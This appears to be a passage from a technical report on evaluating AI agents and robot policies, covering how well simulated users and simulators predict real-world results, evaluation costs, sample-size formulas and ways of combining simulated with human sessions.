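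The standard for catching a fault was also low. In individual sessions, the measure that caught early stopping favoured the normal session only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A suite with more measures is more likely to catch a fault by chance. If eight independent measures each have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, there is an 18% chance that at least one will flag a fault that has no effect.

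The researchers then used their suite to score six simulated users on 351 sessions.

| Simulated user, scores out of 100 | Ranking agents | Typical behaviour | Faithfulness to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile method with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile method with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile method with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
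| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulated user scored highest on all three levels, because a user can do well on one level without the qualities that another requires. In one session, a simulated user asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files, and another wrote only prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user kept to its goal but called both results "perfect", so its reaction gave no reason to prefer the agent that made the images.

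The ranking scores matter most for choosing an agent, and they are modest. Nine agents form 36 pairs, of which SimulatorArena's simulated user ordered 30 the same way real users did and the Sonnet 5 user ordered 26 the same way. A random order would match at least 26 pairs about 6% of the time. The reference ranking also has a weakness, because a language model inferred it from real users' messages and the same model labelled the simulated users' reactions.

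### From a scanned room to a real robot

Robotics researchers can check a simulation more directly because they can make a virtual copy of a real room and run the same program on a robot in both. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this for the Habitat simulator in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a laboratory room in three layouts and tested nine navigation models along the same routes in the real room and the simulation. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

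With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was a fault in the simulated physics. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, while a real robot would stop, and the models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding.

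The researchers tried different settings and found that turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.844. When they ranked the models by path efficiency, five of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order, down from nine. The 0.844 is probably too high, because they chose the settings that best fit the same nine models in the same room. The best setting also had no noise in the robot's movements, so adding noise measured on real robots, as Habitat's organisers had planned, doesn't necessarily make a simulation more predictive.

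Picking up and moving objects is harder to simulate than navigation because small errors in friction or shape can decide whether a grasp holds. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for testing robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. SIMPLER was designed to rank policies in the same order as tests on a real robot, not to reproduce their real success rates.

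Correlation is an imperfect measure of this. It falls when the relationship is curved, even if the order is right, and it can change a lot through noise when all the policies are about equally good. A rank correlation treats every swap alike, whether the two policies differ by 2 points or 50. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy $i$, it finds the worst swap involving that policy, measured by the real difference in success, and averages over the $N$ policies:

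$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j].$$

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time in the real world. A simulator that swaps the top two has a violation of $(0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 \approx 0.03$, while one that swaps the bottom two has a violation of $(0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.30$. Both have a rank correlation of 0.5, but the second could lead a developer to choose a much worse policy.

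SIMPLER agreed well with real results for the policies in the original study, but less reliably for later ones. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that did very badly at putting an eggplant in a simulated sink but usually succeeded in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) tested five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and in 1,115 runs on a real robot. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

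These figures are rough. With five policies, only an identical order would be statistically significant, and each policy had only about 50 real runs for each type of change to the task, so the real order is uncertain too. REALM had another advantage, which was that it matched the real robot on which changes mattered most. In both, unfamiliar objects reduced success the most and changes in lighting or image quality the least. The correlation for REALM rose to 0.875 after the researchers briefly trained the policies on data from the simulator, but the simulated scores then describe slightly different policies from the originals.

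Some testers skip simulation and make real tests less laborious. *AutoEval* reports a system that runs tests on a physical robot with over 99% less human time, and its results have an average correlation of 0.942 with those of tests run by people. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread the work across seven universities. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and said which did better. The team used 612 such comparisons to rank seven policies. This ranking matched the one from testing every policy on every task more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with fixed tasks did.

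### Simulators that learn from video

Building a physics simulator means modelling every object by hand, and liquids and soft materials are especially difficult. A video model can instead learn to predict what the robot's cameras will show next, given the current view and the robot's planned movements. The policy plans its next movements from the predicted images, and the video model then predicts again. Google DeepMind used a version of its Veo video model this way in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025).

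The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The simulator ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. It was also useful for tests that would be dangerous in the real world. A simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and the team reproduced the behaviour with a real robot and props. But each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during a grasp.

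Other learned simulators err in the opposite direction. Both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality, although the improved one gave a ranking of the policies closer to the real one. In *PlayWorld* (2026), predicted and real success rates correlate at 0.88, but a simulator can hallucinate a success, for instance by showing an object in the gripper after the robot has missed it. *ProWorld* (October 2026) reduces this problem by training on failed actions as well as successful ones, and reports a correlation of 0.95 over three policies and four tasks.

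A correlation over several tasks can be high even if the simulator ranks policies wrongly. Suppose that in the real world policy A succeeds on 25%, 45%, 65% and 85% of attempts at four tasks, and policy B on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If a simulator swaps the two policies' results, it ranks the worse policy higher on every task, but the correlation over the eight pairs of numbers is still 0.98, because the simulator reproduces the differences in difficulty between tasks. A developer choosing between policies therefore needs the correlation within each task, or the order of the policies' averages.

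### Agreement in ranking and agreement in level

A simulator can rank agents correctly even when all the success rates it gives them are wrong, and small errors in those rates can reverse the ranking.

| Success rate | In reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Agent B | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| Agent C | 60% | 30% | 60% |

Simulator X's scores correlate perfectly with the real ones but are all 30 points too low. Simulator Y's scores have the right average and are never more than 10 points off, but they rank the wrong agent first. X is better for choosing an agent or finding out whether a change to one has helped, while Y is better for estimating how many requests will need a human clerk. A claim that an agent is good enough to deploy requires simulated scores that are close to the real ones, because the best of several agents may still fail too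 often.

Some methods can only provide a ranking. A common way to combine comparisons like those in *RoboArena*, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the chance that A beats B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every policy's ability leaves all these chances unchanged, so a tester can't tell from the comparisons whether the best policy completes 90% of tasks or 20%. Atreya and colleagues use a more elaborate version that allows for differences between tasks. They also collected scores for how far each policy got, which give some information about level. If a simulator's error in level is steady, as with X, a tester can measure it in a few real sessions and correct for it, which the next section explains.

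Most of the robot studies tested whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. Both τ-bench studies of conversational agents used only one agent with people, so they measured the error in that agent's score but couldn't show whether simulated customers would rank two agents as people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated some of the simulations with a second agent, but without new human sessions. The November study, in which simulated users ranked 30 of 36 pairs correctly, is more relevant to the airline's choice between agents A and B. But two versions of the same agent are more likely than most pairs to be so close that a simulated user reverses their order.

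## Costs, sample sizes and combining simulated with human sessions

The closer the airline's two agents are in performance, the more sessions it needs to compare them. Prices in 2026 ranged from less than a cent to almost $400 per episode, so the airline may not be able to afford enough sessions.

### What an episode costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes running 21,730 episodes in a shared harness, with 9 models and 9 benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 per episode at September 2025 prices. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark. The median cost per task was $0.18 for competitive programming, $0.44 for τ-bench's airline tasks and $3.26 for fixing software bugs. For the airline tasks, it ranged from $0.01 to $3.61, depending on the model and harness.

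Newer tests cover a wider range, mainly because some tasks now take hours. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on construction companies' finances, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) on customer service, and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) on AI research tasks. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents turn videos into working simulations, and in *AutoformBench* (2026) they translate advanced mathematics into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents up to three hours at a command line.

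| Test | Date | Model fees per episode |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | June 2026 | Under 2 cents for open-weight models, an estimated 6 to 29 cents for Claude models |
| Banerjee and colleagues | December 2026 | 1 to 34 cents, without the simulated customer and the judge |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | August 2026 | $3.90 to $89.90 |
| *Video2World* | October 2026 | About $6 to $14 for leading models |
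| *AutoformBench* | November 2026 | $41 on average |
| Li and colleagues | October 2026 | $3.71 to $397, $48 on average |

Long episodes are expensive because the harness usually sends the whole history to the model at every step, so doubling the number of steps more than doubles the cost. In Li and colleagues' test, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solutions. (They ignored the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so the third hour's real share of spending is probably lower.) Average cost also depends heavily on which models a tester includes. Without GPT-6 Astra, the October average would be $23.50 instead of $48. The first version of the same benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), cost an average of $10.80 per task in July, with half the time limit.

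Failed tasks can cost far more than solved ones. Running GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per task it failed to solve and $101 per task it solved. A budget based on a pilot with easy tasks will therefore be too low.

Grading can cost more than running the agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives figures for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers. An attempt at one paper cost about $400 with OpenAI's o1 model. Grading it cost $66 with a small model as the judge and would have cost about $830 with o1. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times instead of once would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, according to the same article.

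These prices go out of date quickly. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how thorough testing of new capabilities is becoming more expensive, perhaps reaching millions of dollars a year, while the cost of using any given capability falls rapidly once a model has it.

### What people cost

Several 2026 studies recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid research, and paid roughly £8 to £12 or $15 an hour. *Is That Clear?* (2026) paid £3.20 for three conversations with a language model, which took a median of 17 minutes in total. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* paid $10 for about 40 minutes. Group sessions cost more because several people must be online together. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) paid each member of a three-person group $15 for three tasks, which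 comes to $15 per group task before bonuses.

Some sessions are unusable. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports 293 submissions, of which 240 were valid. Of the rest, 18 came from people who failed comprehension checks and 35 from people who broke the rules, for instance by trying to get at the solutions behind the web page. At that rate, a tester who pays for every submission would spend 22% more per usable one than if all were usable.

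Published evaluations seldom include figures for expert pay. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, compares agents with 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts would cost up to $56,800. Running one agent through the benchmark once costs $140 to $840 in computing, so the human baseline could easily be the largest item in the budget.

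### When building a simulation pays off

Simulated sessions are cheap to run but require preparation. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one existing benchmark could take a person-week before their shared harness cut the time to hours. Writing a new environment takes longer.

The airline needs a dummy booking system whether a person or a language model plays the customer, so that cost doesn't affect the choice between them. The relevant fixed cost is the extra work of writing the customers' instructions and checking that the simulated customers follow them. If this takes two weeks at $100 an hour, it costs $8,000. The running costs might look like this.

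| Cost per session | Simulated customer | Paid participant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, at the median for τ-bench's airline tasks | $0.44 | $0.44 |
| Customer | $0.06 | $2.50 |
| Recruitment site's fee, assumed to be a third of pay | – | $0.83 |
| Allowance for unusable sessions, 22% | – | $0.83 |
| Total | $0.50 | $4.60 |

The participant's $2.50 is for ten minutes at $15 an hour. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, people were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four τ-bench conversations, so ten minutes each is realistic. If $F$ is the extra fixed cost, $h$ the cost of a live session and $s$ the cost of a simulated one, simulation becomes cheaper after

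$$\frac{F}{h-s} = \frac{8{,}000}{4.60-0.50} \approx 1{,}950$$

sessions. Checking the simulated customers against people in 200 live sessions would add $920 to the fixed cost and raise the break-even point to about 2,180. If the customer's part requires an expert at $100 an hour, a ten-minute session costs about $17, and the original $8,000 pays for itself after some 480 sessions.

An airline that plans a single comparison of two agents may therefore be better off paying people, while one that tests a new version every week will soon recover the cost of a simulation. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good neural-network designs, is an extreme case. Its developers used over 100 years of processor time on Google's AI chips to train the candidate networks in advance, and stored the results. Researchers can now compare two search methods mostly by looking up those results,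 whereas each run would otherwise take from one to more than 100 hours on a graphics processor.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

Suppose the agents' true success rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$. The airline wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every session is independent, it needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

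sessions per agent. To tell 60% from 50%, that is about 385. To tell 60% from 55%, it is about 1,530, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. At $4.60 a session, the two comparisons would cost about $3,500 and $14,100 for both agents together.

Many published rankings rest on fewer sessions than this. Banerjee and colleagues tested 16 systems, and the top eight scored between 80.7% and 83.6%. Telling the first from the eighth would take about 2,800 independent tasks per system, five times the benchmark's 555. Gemini 3.8 Flash led in all three repeat rounds, while systems with similar scores swapped places. Because the rounds used the same tasks, the repeats don't establish whether it would also lead on 555 new ones.

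### Several sessions from the same person

Sessions aren't independent if the same person does several. Someone who writes confusing messages will tend to do so every time, so the fourth session adds less information than the first. With $m$ sessions per person and a correlation of $r$ between one person's results, the required number of sessions rises by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\,r.$$

If each person does four sessions and $r=0.1$, the number of sessions needed rises by a factor of 1.3, from 385 to about 500. The airline would then need 125 people per agent, instead of 385 people doing one session each.

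Fewer people also means fewer briefings. If a briefing takes 5 minutes and a session takes 10, one session per person takes 15 minutes of paid time. Getting the same amount of information takes 13.8 minutes with two sessions per person, 14.6 with four, and 18 with eight. Two to four sessions per person are therefore a sensible choice under these assumptions, but a pilot should check $r$, because at $r=0.3$ four sessions per person would take more paid time than one for the same amount of information.

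The same formula applies to repeated runs of a task, where the correlation is usually much higher. If the tasks' success rates are evenly distributed between 0 and 100%, $r$ is 1/3. Running 50 tasks eight times each gives 400 episodes, but they estimate success on new tasks only about as precisely as single runs of 120 different tasks. Even unlimited repeats of those 50 tasks would be no more precise than single runs of 150 different tasks. Repeats are still necessary for pass^k, but a tester who wants a more precise average should add tasks first.

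### Giving both agents the same tasks

Giving both agents the same tasks removes the noise that arises when one agent happens to get easier tasks. Suppose A completes 60 of 100 tasks and B completes 50. If their results are unrelated, A alone will complete about 30 of the tasks and B alone will complete about 20. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, these numbers fall to about 18 and 8. The difference is still 10, but the agents' results now differ on 26 tasks instead of 50, so chance alone is less likely to produce a difference that large.

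| Correlation between the agents' results on the same task | Tasks needed to tell 60% from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 385 |
| 0.3 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 193 |
| 0.77 | 89 |

The last row is close to the most a tester can hope for. In two of Banerjee and colleagues' rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks each time, but 30 results changed between rounds, which implies a correlation of 0.77 between the two rounds. Two slightly different versions of an agent might come close to that in simulation. When people play the customers, the correlation will be lower because each agent gets a different person. The airline can still give both agents the same list of requests at no extra cost.

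### When more tasks don't help

A larger sample reduces only the noise it averages over. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to find which conclusions would hold if someone repeated the evaluation under new conditions. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models do well in one harness and badly in another.

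For ranking models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues define reliability as

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance due to models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance due to models suiting particular harnesses, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. The tester runs $n_i$ tasks in $n_a$ harnesses. If $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ are equal, a test with one harness can't exceed a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks it includes. A second harness raises the limit to 0.67.

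On the real benchmarks, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of ranking models across varied work from 0.44 to 0.75. These projections are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses. A researcher who wants to know which model is best should pay for a second harness before going from one thousand tasks to two thousand. The projections matter less to the airline, which is choosing between complete systems and can spend its money on tasks and customers.

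### Correcting simulated results with a few human sessions

The airline can also combine simulated and human sessions. The simplest way is to measure the average gap between simulated and real success on some tasks, then subtract it from the simulated score on all tasks. A weighted version of this correction is usually more precise.

Suppose the airline chooses $n$ tasks at random and runs them both with people and with simulated customers. It also runs simulated customers on a separate random sample of $N$ tasks from the same pool. Its estimate of success with people is

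$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + w\,\big(\bar S_N-\bar S_n\big),$$

where $\bar Y_n$ is the average with people, $\bar S_n$ is the simulated average on the same tasks, $\bar S_N$ is the simulated average on the large sample, and $w$ is a weight.

For example, the agent succeeds in 58% of 100 sessions with people. With simulated customers, it succeeds on 74% of the same tasks and 70% of 2,000 other tasks, so the 100 tasks were apparently a little easier than average. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is $58+0.5\times(70-74)=56\%$. The simulated customers' 16-point advantage doesn't bias the estimate, because it raises both simulated averages and cancels when the airline subtracts one from the other.

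Let $c$ be the correlation across tasks between human and simulated outcomes, and $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_S$ their standard deviations. The best weight is

$$w=c\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n},$$

and it multiplies the variance of the human average by

$$1-c^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}.$$

This factor approaches $1-c^2$ as the simulated sample grows very large. Dividing the number of human sessions by the factor gives the number of human sessions needed for the same precision without simulation.

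| Correlation $c$ | Value of 100 human sessions with 1,000 simulated tasks | With a very large simulated sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 239 | 278 |

Subtracting the average gap is the same as setting $w=1$, which gives too much weight to a weak simulation. In the example, with $c=0.5$, the estimate would then be about as uncertain as one from the 100 human sessions alone. If simulated and human results are unrelated, as they were for naming medical conditions in the Oxford study, the best weight is zero.

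A correlation of 0.8 between simulated and human results will be rare when each outcome is a single pass or fail, because it requires that people nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on most tasks. Even if simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones, luck would make some simulated runs end differently from human sessions on the same task. If the tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the correlation between single runs and single sessions would be only 1/3. Averaging many simulated runs of each task would raise it to 0.58 at most, and combining those runs with 100 human sessions would then give an estimate no more precise than 150 human sessions alone.

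The gain also has to justify the cost of the simulated sessions. If the airline buys the best mix of both, the cost of reaching a given precision, relative to using people alone, is

$$\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\sqrt{s/h}\right)^2.$$

| Correlation $c$ | Participants at $4.60 a session | Experts at $17 a session | Simulated sessions already paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 106% | 91% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 54% | 36% |

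At $c=0.5$, paying for more participants would be cheaper than buying simulated sessions for the correction. The method is most useful when people's time is expensive or when a team has already run thousands of simulated sessions for other reasons.

### What the correction requires

Most importantly, the airline has to choose the human-tested tasks at random from the pool it wants to draw conclusions about. If staff pick tasks that look interesting, or participants swap difficult requests for easy ones, the human average no longer represents the pool, and the simulated averages can't be relied on to correct the bias. Seshadri and colleagues took equal numbers of tasks from each difficulty level, which covers the range well, but a tester estimating success on the whole benchmark would have to weight each level by its share of the benchmark's tasks.

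The agent, harness, scorer and simulated customer must also stay the same in both samples. The airline shouldn't adjust the simulated customer to fit the human sessions it uses for the correction, because the gap would then look smaller on those tasks than on the rest. It also shouldn't try several weights on the same 100 sessions and keep the result it likes best. Instead, it can set $w$ from an earlier study, or estimate it on one half of the data and apply it to the other.

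The correction can't make paid participants behave more like real passengers. If the participants are more patient, the corrected score measures the agent's success with patient people. A session still counts as a failure if the person leaves early.

Many researchers use a simpler argument, showing that simulated people behave like real ones in one setting and then relying on the simulation in a related one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this practice in behavioural science and argues that such resemblance can't rule out systematic error, even under favourable conditions. It cites a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had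 not been significant in people, a problem that checking only the first figure would miss.

A simulated customer that writes short, impatient messages might seem realistic to a reviewer and still complete far too many bookings. The correction doesn't depend on the reviewer's impression. If the sampling is random, a poor simulation makes the correction less useful but doesn't bias the estimate towards the simulated score. Hullman and colleagues still recommend simulations for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or deciding which experiment to run with people.

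### A plan in stages

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. They also recommend reporting whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation.

1. Run every version on the same 500 requests with simulated customers, for $2,500, after a pilot to find faults in the scorer and harness.
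2. Keep the best three versions, plus one chosen at random from the other seven.
3. Run those four with people on the same 200 requests, drawn at random within each type and level of difficulty. This takes 800 sessions and costs about $3,700.
4. Compare the two rankings, and buy more human sessions for any pair whose order matters and remains unclear.

The randomly chosen version checks the simulation stage. If it does as well with people as the three leaders, the simulation may have discarded other good versions too. One version can't establish this, but without it there would be no chance of noticing. The human sessions also give a fresh estimate of the top version's success rate, which is useful because the best of ten simulated scores is probably too high.

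If two versions handle the same 200 requests and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of about 8 points. If the version that led in simulation scores 12 points below another version with people, the simulated ranking has failed, and the airline should go by the human result. If it scores only 3 points below, the gap is too small to confirm or overturn the ranking, and the airline could pay for more sessions or choose the cheaper version.

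Testers should decide how many sessions to run before looking at the results. A tester who checks for significance five times and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of finding a difference between two identical agents, instead of the 5% chance with a single check.

### Choosing the next task

A fixed list spends as much effort on tasks that every agent completes as on tasks that separate them. *AutoformBench* contains 59 tasks that none of nine models solved. They took $29,900, or 24% of all the money spent, and contributed nothing to the ranking. (A few of them are still worth keeping, to notice when a new model succeeds.)

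Ndzomga tested running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of tasks while largely preserving the rankings. Tasks of middling difficulty are more useful because the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only 0.09 when $p$ is 10%. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut the computing needed for some static tests by a factor of 100 to 200, compared with 2 to 3.5 for agent tests.

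Reduced task sets preserve agents' rankings better than they predict their scores. In Ndzomga's experiments, the best selection methods gave rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark, even for agents in harnesses that the selection hadn't used. In some of those tests, the methods predicted the actual scores much less well, explaining as little as 54% of the variation. In the hardest case for ranking, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order, and the rest were probably the pairs with the closest scores.

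An algorithm can also choose which agents to test, and on which tasks, as results come in. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives their scores, updates its ranking and picks again. They judge an algorithm by its average ranking error over all rounds, so one that finds a good ranking early scores better than one that finds it late. For testers who care only about the best few agents, the error also counts how many of those agents are missing from the top of the ranking.

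The study compared several algorithms on artificial data and on records of agents playing Atari video games. Elo, the rating system used in chess, was consistently reliable. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did about as well on the artificial data and significantly better on the Atari records. The standard version of Elo picked its tasks and agents at random, so its success came from how it combined the results. Choosing tasks that represented the whole set helped when different tasks ranked the agents very differently.

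Cutting episodes short also saves money, but it can change the ranking. If Li and colleagues had stopped every run after one hour, they would have saved about four fifths of the cost, but Hunyuan hy4, a model that works slowly and solves many tasks late, would have fallen from fourth place to ninth.

Actively choosing which requests to test conflicts with the random selection needed to estimate the success rate. The airline can do both if it gives every request a known chance of selection and weights each result by the inverse of that chance. Suppose 100 of its 500 requests are hard and 400 are easy. It selects each hard request with probability 0.4 and each easy one with probability 0.1, so it expects about 40 of each. If the agent completes 30% of the hard requests and 80% of the easy ones, the plain average is 55%. Counting each hard result 2.5 times and each easy one 10 times gives 70%,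 the right estimate for the full list.
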